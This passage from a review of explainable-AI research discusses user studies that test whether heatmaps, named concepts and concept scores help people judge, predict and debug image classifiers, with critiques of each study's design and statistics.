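At least 40 workers gave 200 ratings for each network and pair of methods. On average, they found IBD more reasonable than each of the other three methods for every network tested. The paper shows the size of this preference only in a bar chart. With 200 independent ratings, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so a narrow lead for one network could be due to chance.

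Commenting on the explanations for a photograph of a locker room, one rater preferred IBD to Network Dissection because IBD explained more of the things usually found there. Another objected that Network Dissection listed features that don't belong in a locker room. This is a likely weakness of unit labels, since a unit that adds to the "locker room" score may have a label from a very different scene. Some labels are also wrong, as the earlier crowd check of AlexNet's units showed.

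In one comparison of IBD with CAM, one rater preferred CAM's single map because it was simpler, while another preferred IBD because it gave more pictures and details. IBD shows more maps than CAM and also names them, so the experiment can't show how much the names contributed. Showing people the same four maps with and without names would separate the two effects.

The second experiment tested whether an explanation helps people tell a better network from a worse one. This time both robots used the same explanation method but different networks. One was always ResNet-50, and the other was AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet-18 or a mirror-image copy of ResNet-50. The researchers used only photographs for which both networks made the same prediction, so raters had to rely on the explanations.

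With IBD, raters found ResNet-50 more trustworthy than the three other networks and mostly judged the mirrored copy equally trustworthy. For a photograph of a ship's galley, one rater noticed that both networks had detected the stove but only ResNet-50 had also detected the work surface. Another rater, who saw CAM maps for the same two predictions, thought that both networks had the same focus.

IBD outperformed CAM in this test but was only similar to, or marginally better than, Grad-CAM. For a ResNet, CAM and Grad-CAM highlight the same pixels, because Grad-CAM's averaged gradients equal CAM's class weights up to a constant factor. Any difference between their results must therefore come from the AlexNet and VGG16 comparisons or from chance. So the second experiment is weaker evidence for named heatmaps than the first.

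### What does a "reasonable" rating measure?

Raters can find an explanation plausible, and so call it reasonable, without understanding the network. Someone who had never seen the network could write "locker, bench, towel" under the photograph, and raters would presumably call that reasonable too. The researchers didn't ask raters what they had learned about the network or how it would classify another photograph.

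The comparison also favoured IBD in some ways. Its developers ran the test, and they built the competing explanation from Network Dissection, which wasn't designed to explain single predictions. The raters weren't shown TCAV scores, which would have required a different task.

Studies of other kinds of explanation confirm that people's approval of an explanation can differ from their understanding. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested explanations of an AI that helped people judge the nutritional content of meals. People's preferences did not reliably predict how well they performed with an explanation. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), participants learned about Social Security decisions, and their satisfaction correlated only weakly with their test results. They were satisfied even with placebic explanations, which look like reasons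 but contain nothing useful.

*When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) found a similar problem with concept-based explanations. A simulated AI judged from photographs whether people near railway tracks were in danger. To explain each judgement, the researchers showed five other photographs that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. The AI was supposedly using any feature that all five shared with the original photograph and ignoring any feature that varied among them.

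An AI that judges danger should use the person's distance from the tracks but ignore the scenery. The 59 participants rated how well the AI had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Property | Average rating if all five photographs matched | Average rating if the property varied |
|---|---|---|
| distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| direction the person faces | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| what the person is doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
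| background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the background difference was not. An instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity could mean the AI would fail on other images. Even so, 40 participants rated matching and varied backgrounds within five points of each other, and 14 preferred matching backgrounds. Only five gave the right response, which was to prefer varied backgrounds.

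An earlier study with the same scenario, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), also found that people prefer close matches. Participants rated the AI lower when its concept photographs showed people doing various things on the tracks than when the activity matched the original. These ratings were about as low as when the activity was consistently wrong. People seem to judge an explanation partly by how closely it resembles the picture in front of them. The locker-room comments fit this pattern, since the raters checked the concepts against what they expected to find in the room.

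### What users of a bird app wanted

Interviews can reveal why people like or dislike an explanation. *Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. The participants ranged from beginners to experts in both birds and AI. Each saw three real identifications: one that was correct, one mistake that an experienced birder might also make, and one mistake that no person would make.

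The researchers had no access to Merlin's models, so they mocked up four explanations for each identification. One was a heatmap, and another showed similar photographs from the training data. The concept explanation listed properties such as "long beak", with weights that added up to a score. The prototype explanation drew boxes around parts of the bird and matched each one to a part of another photograph.

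Participants disagreed most about heatmaps. One said "it hits you right away", and another said "I hate those things". Half of the 20 participants found the heatmaps too coarse or uninformative, often because they highlighted the whole bird. Birders look for small marks, such as the white eyebrow that distinguishes a marsh wren from a house wren. One participant found the heatmap useful because it hadn't highlighted the areas that separate the two wrens, which explained the app's mistake.

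Participants found the similar photographs easy to understand, but eight participants thought the photographs added little. A photograph that resembles the user's own doesn't show which features the two share.

Most participants liked the concept explanations because people learn to identify birds the same way, one feature at a time. They could also check each concept separately. One participant said they would distrust an identification that mentioned red feathers if the photograph showed none. Several wanted more specific terms than "long beak" or "white body", such as the names birders use for parts of the wing and head.

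The weights were less popular. One participant asked whether 1.7 was good. Four participants, three of whom knew little about AI, found this kind of explanation overwhelming or unattractive. The mock-ups were much shorter than the 37-concept bedroom explanation, so numbers can put people off even when an explanation has far fewer concepts than the limit of 32 that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend.

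Fourteen participants named the prototype explanation as a favourite. It also divides the bird into parts, but it shows where they are and uses no numbers. Some of the boxes were hard to interpret, and one participant had to compare both pictures to work out which property the boxes were meant to show. Four participants suggested combining prototypes with concepts. The researchers propose a similar design, in which a user taps a box to see its name.

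A named box is similar to one of IBD's named heatmaps, so the interviews suggest that people would like named heatmaps, especially without the percentages. However, nobody in the study saw one. The mock-ups also had an advantage over real explanations because people had designed them to make sense. Participants would probably have liked IBD's "airplane" label at a crosswalk less. Birds also suit this approach unusually well, since birders already have names for the relevant parts.

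### Unit labels with a heatmap for each

*LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger et al., 2025) tested explanations from a real network and a language model. It used the five most relevant units of a VGG16 trained on ImageNet to explain the network's predictions. GPT-4o described what each unit's most representative images had in common, then explained how this pattern related to the highlighted area of the photograph being classified.

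For an American chameleon, the unit descriptions were "lizards" (40.6%), "elongated shapes with distinct edges" (21.4%), "elongated green leaves or stems" (21.3%), "rough, scaly texture" (8.6%) and "circular holes or openings" (8.1%). The last unit responded to the lizard's eye. The percentages add up to 100 even though the layer has many more than five units, so a reader can't tell how much the others contributed.

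Twenty-one volunteers judged the explanations of eight photographs. They agreed far more often with the explanation of the most relevant unit than with those of the other four:

| Statement | Agreement, most relevant unit | Agreement, the other four units |
|---|---|---|
| The label describes a common pattern in the unit's images | 94% | 70–77% |
| The description identifies the highlighted area in the new photograph | 85% | 52–58% |
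| The explanation of the concept's presence is reasonable | 92% | 58–63% |
| It is useful for understanding the prediction | 92% | 56–58% |

A label can describe a unit clearly and still leave people unsure what the unit is doing in a particular photograph. Across all units, volunteers agreed with 78% of the pattern descriptions, but agreed that the description matched the highlighted area in only 61% of cases. When they agreed with both, they found the explanation useful in 89% of cases, compared with 65% overall.

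GPT-4o's explanations may have made some mismatches look more sensible than they were. One unit's images showed wooden sticks and matches, but the unit also responded to the French fries in a photograph of a cheeseburger. GPT-4o generated the explanation that fries have a similar shape and often come with cheeseburgers. This could be correct, but its prompt required it to look for shared visual features or a common association before concluding that the unit had made a mistake. The volunteers had no other explanations to compare, so the study doesn't show whether the text helped more than the images and heatmaps alone.

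### Does showing the location make a concept clearer?

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of location directly. Its model contains a sparse autoencoder and makes its predictions from the autoencoder's features alone. Special layers in the rest of the network let the researchers trace each feature back to the pixels that activated it.

They randomly chose 100 features from an early layer and 100 from a late one. For comparison, they added 30 units from each layer of a similar network without the autoencoder. Participants saw the ten images that most activated a feature or unit, without concept names, and rated from 1 to 5 how interpretable and consistent the concept was.

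Each feature had two versions, one with maps of where it occurred in the images and one without. The researchers divided the participants into ten groups so that nobody saw both versions of the same feature, because anyone who had already seen the maps would know what to look for in the version without them. The study had 38 complete responses.

Participants found the autoencoder features far more interpretable than the units in both layers. The maps also raised the ratings, mainly in the early layer, where the average increase was about 0.5 points. For one feature that responds to upward curves, the rating rose by 2.5 points. A map helps here because ten photographs of different objects may all contain a curve but also share many other properties, and only the map shows which one the feature responds to. A map adds less for a late-layer feature that responds to bicycle helmets, because the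 helmets already stand out.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The researchers charted it only for features with an average rating of 2.5 or less without the maps. Only about four people rated each version, so some of these features will have scored low by chance. Their ratings would tend to rise with new raters even if the maps made no difference. Comparing all 200 features would avoid this problem.

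A high rating also doesn't show that people saw the same concept. One person might give a feature 5 points because all the images show helmets, and another because they all show cyclists. Researchers can only test for this by asking people what they see.

### Do people recognise the same concept?

In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) asked people which explanations they found clearer. In their method, GPT-4o proposes a list of visual properties for each class, such as "yellow beak". A segmentation model finds these properties in images of the class, and the method drops those that are too rare or cover too little of the object. It then calculates a concept vector from the remaining image segments and uses it to draw heatmaps.

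The study compared ConEx with two methods that find concepts without a list of names: MCD, which splits activations into multi-dimensional concepts, and ACE, which groups similar image segments. Fifty-eight participants each saw 15 ImageNet photographs with one concept highlighted. They had to match it to one of five concepts from the same class, each illustrated by ten example images, and could choose up to three or none. They also said whether they recognised each concept and, if so, described it in one or two words.

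The researchers converted the descriptions into word vectors, in which words with related meanings are close together, and measured how similar the descriptions were. If a concept is clear, different people should describe it in similar words, and those words should differ from the ones used for other concepts.

| Measure | ConEx | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 72.1% | 58.5% | 34.3% |
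| Concepts that participants recognised | 70.5% | 49.5% | 62.3% |
| Similarity of descriptions, same concept | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Similarity of descriptions, different concepts | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

ConEx was significantly better than both other methods on all four measures. The gap between the last two rows is 0.24 for ConEx, so people's descriptions of the same concept were much more alike than their descriptions of different concepts. The gap is only 0.07 for ACE and 0.08 for MCD, so their concepts apparently either looked alike or meant different things to different people.

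The matching scores are harder to interpret because participants could pick more than one concept. Someone guessing at random will be right 20% of the time with one pick from the five concepts, but 60% of the time with three. Unless the researchers corrected for extra choices, a score of 58.5% could be close to guessing for some participants.

Participants said they recognised 62% of MCD's concepts, but they made the right match only 34% of the time. This is another reason to test what people can do with an explanation instead of relying on their impression of it.

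The results suggest that concepts are clearer when a method starts from named properties, as ConEx does. IBD and TCAV also do this, but the study did not include them. But ConEx also differs from ACE and MCD in how it selects image segments and calculates its vectors, and these differences may have affected the results. Participants judged only what the images had in common, so a concept they found clear may be one that the network barely uses.

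### The missing test of class-level scores

The same 58 people also rated ConEx's lists of concepts for ten whole classes. On a 10-point scale, the lists averaged 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for how well they matched the class. The test didn't include lists from any other method, so it isn't clear how these ratings compare.

A list of concepts is also easier to read than a set of TCAV scores, although none of these experiments included such scores. The original TCAV study showed people only saliency maps, which they often misread, but scores can be misread too. If "bed" has a score of 0.9 for "bedroom", then slightly strengthening the "bed" concept would raise the classifier's output for "bedroom" in 90% of the bedroom photographs. A user may instead think that beds make up 90% of the evidence, or that 90% of the bedroom photographs contain a bed. Asking people to choose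 among these three interpretations would be a simple first test of how clear the scores are.

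## Which explanations help people predict what a classifier will do?

In a forward prediction test, people see an image and guess what a classifier will output for it. If an explanation helps them understand the classifier, their guesses should become more accurate. Many papers call this property simulatability.

The right answer in such a test is the classifier's output, even when that output is wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests part-based explanations with photographs of birds, therefore scores participants separately on naming the bird and on predicting the classifier's output. A participant may name the bird correctly but fail to foresee the classifier's mistake, or the reverse.

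An explanation can reveal the classifier's prediction if people can see it while they guess. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, describe an extreme case in which the explanation encodes only the predicted class, so everyone could guess correctly without learning how the classifier works. They therefore show explanations only while people learn about the classifier and remove them for the test.

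With this design, testing one method in one scenario costs about $50. Studies with people are still hard to scale, so some researchers have language models predict the classifier's output instead. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can make these predictions without using the explanations. A correct prediction by a language model is therefore not evidence that the explanation was useful.

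### Class-level scores and scores for single images

Schrouff and colleagues tested explanations at different levels with 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners. For each of 40 photographs from the internet, participants said whether they would label it "zebra" themselves and whether an Inception network trained on ImageNet would do so. They all learned beforehand that the network recognised 92% of ImageNet's zebra photographs. They also saw three of its predictions, including one mistake.

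The first group got no explanation. The second saw class-level scores for six concepts: animal, stripes, savannah, four legs, horse shape and black-and-white colouring. The third saw these scores plus the six scores for the photograph in question. All the scores came from integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS), the researchers' alternative to the TCAV score.

Participants' own labels served to sort the photographs. If at least 80% of them agreed on a label, the researchers treated it as correct, and they classed the other ten photographs as difficult. The table shows how accurately each group predicted the network's output:

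| Explanation | People | All images | Network was right | Difficult images | Network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 27 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| class-level scores | 28 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| class-level and per-image scores | 23 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The breakdown is only approximate. Weighted by the number of images, its three columns give 0.78 for the last group, not 0.82.

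Class-level scores alone did not help. Accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.65 (p = 0.03), a drop that would not be significant after a correction for comparing three groups. Adding per-image scores raised accuracy significantly, but the gain was not significant for the 11 photographs that the network got wrong, which are the cases where a user most needs to understand the network.

Participants in the third group also agreed more with each other about what the network would do. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, average agreement between pairs of participants was 0.60, compared with 0.35 without explanations and 0.28 with class-level scores. When participants gave their own labels, agreement was about 0.6 in every group.

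The task put class-level scores at a disadvantage. The scores are the same for every photograph, so participants had to work out which concepts the network would detect in each one. Many photographs were edge cases, such as a cross between a zebra and a donkey, for which a class average is a poor guide. Participants probably also learned little from the scores, since most people would expect a zebra classifier to respond to animals and stripes.

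It isn't clear how much the per-image scores help on their own, because no group saw them without the class-level scores. Some participants said they combined the two, giving more weight to concepts that mattered for the class. The per-image scores also didn't show where in the image a concept was, so the experiment supports explaining single predictions but doesn't test named heatmaps like IBD's.

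Some of the improvement may come from scores that reveal the classifier's prediction. In the two-class formula for ICS, $\cos^2\theta\,(p(x) - 0.5)$, the predicted probability $p(x)$ determines the score's sign, while the angle $\theta$ between the concept vector and the class weights affects only its size. If $\cos^2\theta$ is 0.25, the score is 0.1 when $p(x)$ is 0.9 and −0.1 when $p(x)$ is 0.1. For a given image, every concept's score has the same sign, so a participant could read the prediction from the signs and ignore the concept names.

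The zebra network has 1,000 classes, so its scores don't follow this formula exactly, but the instructions told participants that positive scores make "zebra" more likely and negative scores make it less likely. For the cross between a zebra and a donkey, all the scores were zero, and the network did not predict "zebra". Participants weren't sure how to read such cases, and asked whether the six concepts covered enough and whether zeros meant that the network would not predict the class. Removing the scores before the guess, as Colin and colleagues do, would show how much participants had learned about the network itself.

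### How many concepts can people use?

Schrouff and colleagues used six concepts, but other explanations list dozens. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the effect of the number of concepts with 125 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each explanation was a weighted sum of concepts, like the 37-concept bedroom example at the start, but with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. A fourth version replaced the concepts with ten photographs that the network had assigned to each class.

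In the concept versions, workers ticked every concept they could see in a photograph. The interface added up the weights of the ticked concepts and showed a running score for each of four scene classes. Workers then chose the class they thought the network had predicted.

| Explanation | Share of the concepts present that workers recognised | Median time per image | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
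| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| example photographs | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Workers took longer overall with longer lists but spent less time on each concept: 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts versus 2.2 seconds with 8. They also missed more of the concepts that were present.

For the concept versions, the researchers calculated the accuracy in the table from the workers' ticks, counting the class with the highest score as the prediction. They used only photographs for which ticking exactly the labelled concepts would give the network's actual output, so a worker who did this would have scored 100%. The gap between 64% and 100% therefore comes entirely from differences between the workers' ticks and the dataset's labels. Accuracy would probably be even lower in ordinary use, because the weighted sum doesn't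 always match the network's output.

All versions did much better than random guessing, which would give 25%. The 4.8-point advantage of 8 concepts over example photographs is too small to be meaningful. With 25 people in each group and large differences between individuals, its standard error is about 7.7 points.

Workers overlooked more concepts but accuracy stayed the same, probably because some mistakes matter less than others. In the bedroom example, overlooking the bed would lower the class's score by 4.2 points, but overlooking the blind would lower it by only 0.7. If the concepts added to a longer list have small weights, missing them rarely changes which class comes first.

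In a separate task, workers chose how many concepts they preferred. They saw how often explanations of each length matched the network's predictions, so they could weigh simplicity against correctness. Eight concepts got 28% of the votes, 16 got 33%, 32 got 21% and 64 got 6%. The recommendation to stay below 32 relies on preferences, recognition and time, since accuracy did not fall and no group worked with more than 32 concepts.

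Ramaswamy and colleagues tested weighted sums as explanations, generated with their own simple method. IBD also uses a weighted sum, but its users don't have to find the concepts themselves. They would therefore avoid the errors that lowered accuracy in that study, but would have to trust IBD's concept detectors.

### Concepts for a class, with and without heatmaps

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest test of adding heatmaps to concepts. The method takes crops from images that a network assigns to one class and splits the crops' activations into a small number of directions. Each direction is an unnamed concept, and the user sees the crops that activate it most.

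To measure a concept's importance for the class, CRAFT scales the amounts of all concepts by random factors between 0 and 1 and records how the network's output $Y$ varies. The importance of concept $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for the factors of all the other concepts. This is the share of the variation that remains, on average, when only concept $i$ can still change. For example, if $Y = 3M_1 + M_2$, the first concept has an importance of 0.9 and the second 0.1. TCAV would give both a score of 1, because both raise the output. For single images, CRAFT adds a heatmap for each concept.

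Fel and colleagues used the test that Colin and colleagues developed. Participants see five images with the network's predictions and an explanation, then predict its output for seven new images without an explanation. They repeat this twice with more images. Each participant sees only one kind of explanation, so what they learn from one kind can't affect their predictions with another.

The test has three tasks with two classes each. In the first, a network tells huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, the network separates two plant families by their leaves, which laypeople can't tell apart by shape. The third uses red foxes and kit foxes, which the network often confuses. In the husky and fox tasks, half of the network's predictions are wrong, so knowing the animals doesn't help people predict its output.

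These are the average accuracies over the three rounds:

| Explanation during learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| heatmap that ignores the network | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| ACE: concepts for the class | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT: concepts for the class | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
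| CRAFT: concepts and their heatmaps | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

For huskies and wolves, class-level concepts from CRAFT helped about as much as the best plain heatmap, and combining concepts with their heatmaps helped most. For leaves, the differences between CRAFT and the best heatmaps are too small to interpret, since the earlier study had only about 30 people per condition. The results without an explanation and with plain heatmaps come from that earlier study, so the groups being compared took part at different times.

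Two differences may explain why class-level explanations helped in the husky task but not in the zebra experiment. Participants in the husky task could learn a rule they would not have guessed, that the background decides the prediction, and apply it to any new photograph. CRAFT also showed them concepts as pictures, while the zebra group had to interpret charts of scores.

No explanation beat the baseline for the foxes. Colin and colleagues had already found this for heatmaps and suggested that a heatmap highlighting an ear doesn't show whether the network uses its pointed tip or its broad base. In their data, heatmaps helped less when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked more alike. A crop of an ear doesn't show which feature the network uses either, so CRAFT may not have supplied the missing information. A named concept such as "pointed ears" might, but participants in this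 experiment weren't shown any named concepts.

The concepts for two similar classes can also look almost the same. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, found this for Alaskan malamutes and Siberian huskies. When they combined crops for the malamute's four main concepts into one image, the network gave "husky" a probability of 0.42 and "malamute" only 0.26. When they instead combined crops for concepts that separate the two breeds, it gave "malamute" a probability of 0.81. Such a contrast might help people with the foxes, but the researchers tested it only on networks.

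Higher faithfulness did not make heatmaps more useful in the earlier study. Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness by removing the pixels each map ranked highest and recording how far the class score fell. Some of the maps that did best by this measure helped people least. A method can therefore do well in the automatic tests described in earlier sections and still leave people unable to predict what the network will do.

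### Telling correct predictions from wrong ones

People who use a classifier often have to decide whether to believe its output, which is different from predicting it. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help with this decision in 19 studies of 950 Mechanical Turk workers, 50 per study.

The study compared Grad-CAM with three other methods. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small image regions, so its heatmap is part of the calculation. ProtoPNet matches regions of a photograph to patches from training images, and ProtoTree arranges such matches in a decision tree. None of these methods provides names for its concepts.

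In one task, workers saw a photograph of a bird with a single prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible species and chose the species they thought was right. The researchers hid the species names so that workers couldn't rely on what they knew about birds.

| Method | Believed a correct prediction | Believed a wrong prediction | Chose the right species when the model was right | Chose the right species when the model was wrong |
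|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not tested |

With every method, workers believed more than half of the wrong predictions. With Grad-CAM, they believed wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones. Workers choosing among four explanations did better when the model was right, but when it was wrong, those with Grad-CAM did hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing.

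Workers also had to say which of the four species the model had predicted. BagNet's maps contain the answer, because the model always picks the class with the most strongly activated map, so workers only had to choose the reddest of four pictures. Yet they were right in only 50.4% of cases when the model was correct and 30.0% when it was wrong, apparently because the maps for the leading classes looked too similar.

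Workers rated their understanding of the methods at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, but at 3.5 once they had seen their results. Several said they had done worse than expected, and none said they had done better.

Implausible concept names might help people spot wrong predictions, but plausible names could make a mistake more convincing. Repeating the HIVE tasks with named heatmaps would show which effect is stronger.

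### Do named concepts improve joint decisions?

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested named concepts with people who made decisions together with a model. They used concept bottleneck models, which calculate the class from predicted concepts. Some participants could intervene by changing a concept's value with a slider, then watch the model update its prediction.

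In the larger of two experiments, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Its concepts included the total of the player's cards and whether an ace counted as 11. One version of the model predicted the best move 98.9% of the time and another only 81.3%. The table shows how often the players themselves chose the best move:

| What players saw | With the accurate model | With the less accurate model |
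|---|---|---|
| suggested move | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| suggested move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| same with sliders, players who didn't use them | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| same with sliders, players who used them | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Concepts raised players' accuracy with both models. For the two models together, the improvement was statistically significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which assumes in advance that concepts can't make players worse. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08. The sliders did not improve accuracy significantly. Even with concepts, players did worse than the accurate model would have done alone.

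The smaller experiment involved 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in skin diseases. Each judged ten photographs showing either malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, which is harmless. The model predicted 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right on seven of the ten photographs. Participants were right in 78.3% of cases. The experiment had no group without concepts and no test without the model, so it can't show whether the explanations helped.

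Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often experts agreed with the model. When the experts changed no concepts, they agreed with its diagnosis 81.8% of the time, more often than it was right. When they did change concepts, they agreed with its first diagnosis 65.6% of the time. The researchers conclude that interventions help people adjust their trust to the model's accuracy. But the experts chose when to change concepts, and they may have done so mainly when they already doubted the diagnosis.

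In blackjack, players who intervened agreed with the model in 86.7% of moves, compared with 77.1% for other players. The 86.7% counts agreement with any suggestion the model made, before or after a change. For the first suggestion alone, the rates were almost the same, 76.7% and 77.1%. Players could also move a slider until the model recommended the move they already wanted, which would count as agreement without showing trust.

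Correcting a concept often did not correct the decision. Only 14 of the experts' 93 interventions changed the model's diagnosis. Interventions usually made the concept values more accurate, but they consistently improved final predictions only for the less accurate blackjack model. Furby and colleagues infer that their models give different weights to the concepts than people do.

A list of detected concepts doesn't show how much weight the classifier gives each one, so people have to find out by trial and error. Participants used the sliders less as the experiments went on, possibly because they had learned which concepts mattered. Asking them to predict the model's response before each change would test this directly.

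## Which explanations help people find what a classifier has wrongly learned?

A classifier can do well on its test images and still rely on something irrelevant, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut or a spurious correlation. TCAV's scores for diabetic retinopathy helped one doctor identify a possible cause of an error, but a single case can't show how reliably an explanation exposes shortcuts. To measure that, researchers need a classifier whose faults they already know.

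### Two block animals with known biases

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of eight blocks. "Peeky" has one pair of legs moved towards the middle of its body, and "Stretchy" has that pair moved outwards. In a narrow range of leg positions, both animals are equally likely, so using other cues can improve a classifier's accuracy. The researchers made colour a useful cue by making Stretchies more often red and Peekies more often blue within this range. Block shape matched the animal only outside this range, where the legs were already enough to identify it. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the animal.

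A classifier may not use a bias present in its training images, so the researchers changed one attribute at a time and recorded the effect. Changing the leg position reversed 41.7% of predictions, colour 7.1%, shape 3.9% and background 2.6%. Changes to colour and shape also tended to move the class score in a consistent direction, while changes to background and leg position moved it at random.

The main experiment had 240 participants, divided equally among three kinds of explanation:

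- **Image grid:** 50 images in five columns, from "very certain Peeky" to "very certain Stretchy". This baseline shows only the classifier's outputs.
- **Counterfactuals:** rows of images in which one picture gradually changes so that the classifier's output changes too.
- **Concepts:** example images for five concepts that an algorithm had found in the network, with the matching regions highlighted.

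The counterfactuals were possible because the network is invertible, which means that its activations can be converted back into an image. Its class score is a weighted sum of the activations $z$ with weights $w$. Replacing $z$ with $z + \alpha w$ changes the score by

$$\Delta s = \alpha\,(w \cdot w).$$

With the weights (3, 2, 1) from the bedroom example and $\alpha = 0.5$, the score would rise by 0.5 × 14 = 7. Converting the new activations back shows what an image with that score looks like.

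Participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier, so guessing would give 50%. The researchers excluded 48 people whose written answers were copied or showed serious misunderstandings. These are the shares of correct answers from the other 192:

| Attribute | Correct answer | Image grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leg position | relevant | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
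| colour | relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| block shape | relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| background | irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| posture | irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| all five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The overall difference between counterfactuals and the grid was not significant, but counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias. They also misled some people about the background, which changed slightly along with the relevant attributes. Of the 21 participants who mentioned this change, 12 concluded that the background mattered.

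People shown the concepts did worse than if they had guessed, choosing the two irrelevant attributes, background and posture, more often than the three relevant ones. About 81% called the background relevant and 68% said the same of posture, but only 46% did so for leg position and 32% for colour or shape. Whether posture is irrelevant is debatable, since changing it moved the class score about as much as changing shape did, though not in a consistent direction. That can't explain the results for background or leg position.

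Participants' comments suggest why the concepts failed. As with the coloured digits described earlier, highlighting can't separate colour from shape when both are in the same place. Many people also expected the system to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently. One participant looked for highlights on just the legs and the adjacent part of the spine, but found that "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". Others expected every image to fit a rule. The colour bias was only a tendency, and both animals came in both colours. In all three groups, most people who ruled out colour for that reason missed the bias.

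These results don't test IBD or TCAV directly, because they used unnamed concepts that the algorithm found automatically. The five concepts also correlated only weakly with the class score (0.21 to 0.34), so even a perfect reader might have learned little from them. IBD's heatmaps would still have the problem of overlapping features. A TCAV user could test "red" separately, but would first have to think of testing it.

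### Testing for a suspected shortcut with TCAV

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how much this requirement matters. They added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They then added the same signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes, and counted the network as faulty if more than 85% of the predictions switched to the first class.

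For networks that estimate bone age from hand X-rays, TCAV revealed reliance on the tag or the stripes when the researchers tested these as concepts. It worked less well for the blur, even when they tested that as a concept. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores for the faulty and normal networks did not differ significantly, so a user who hadn't thought to test the tag would have seen nothing unusual.

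In a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, people rated whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only some of them about possible spurious signals. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal classifier, not told | Normal classifier, told | Faulty classifier, not told | Faulty classifier, told |
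|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only participants who had TCAV scores and had been told what to look for rejected the faulty classifier. This is good evidence that a class-level score can confirm a suspicion, but TCAV's advantage is smaller than the rejections alone suggest. These participants also rated the normal classifier lower, so their ratings of the two classifiers differed by one point, the same difference as with SmoothGrad.

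Even when a concept vector seems to confirm a suspicion about an image classifier, the classifier may be relying on a different feature. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that the linear classifiers used to derive concept vectors can be highly accurate while relying on features that merely occur together with the concept.

### Searching for a shortcut nobody has named

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) partly disputes this pessimism, arguing that some explanations may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts. One way to make this easier is to reduce the work needed to test a concept. Nicolson's Oxford thesis, *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (2024), introduces TextCAVs, which need only a word or sentence for each concept. A linear map converts CLIP's representation of the text into a concept vector $v$ in the classifier's last layer. For each class $k$, TextCAVs rank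 concepts by TCAV's sensitivity, $w_k \cdot v$, instead of reducing it to a score of 0 or 1.

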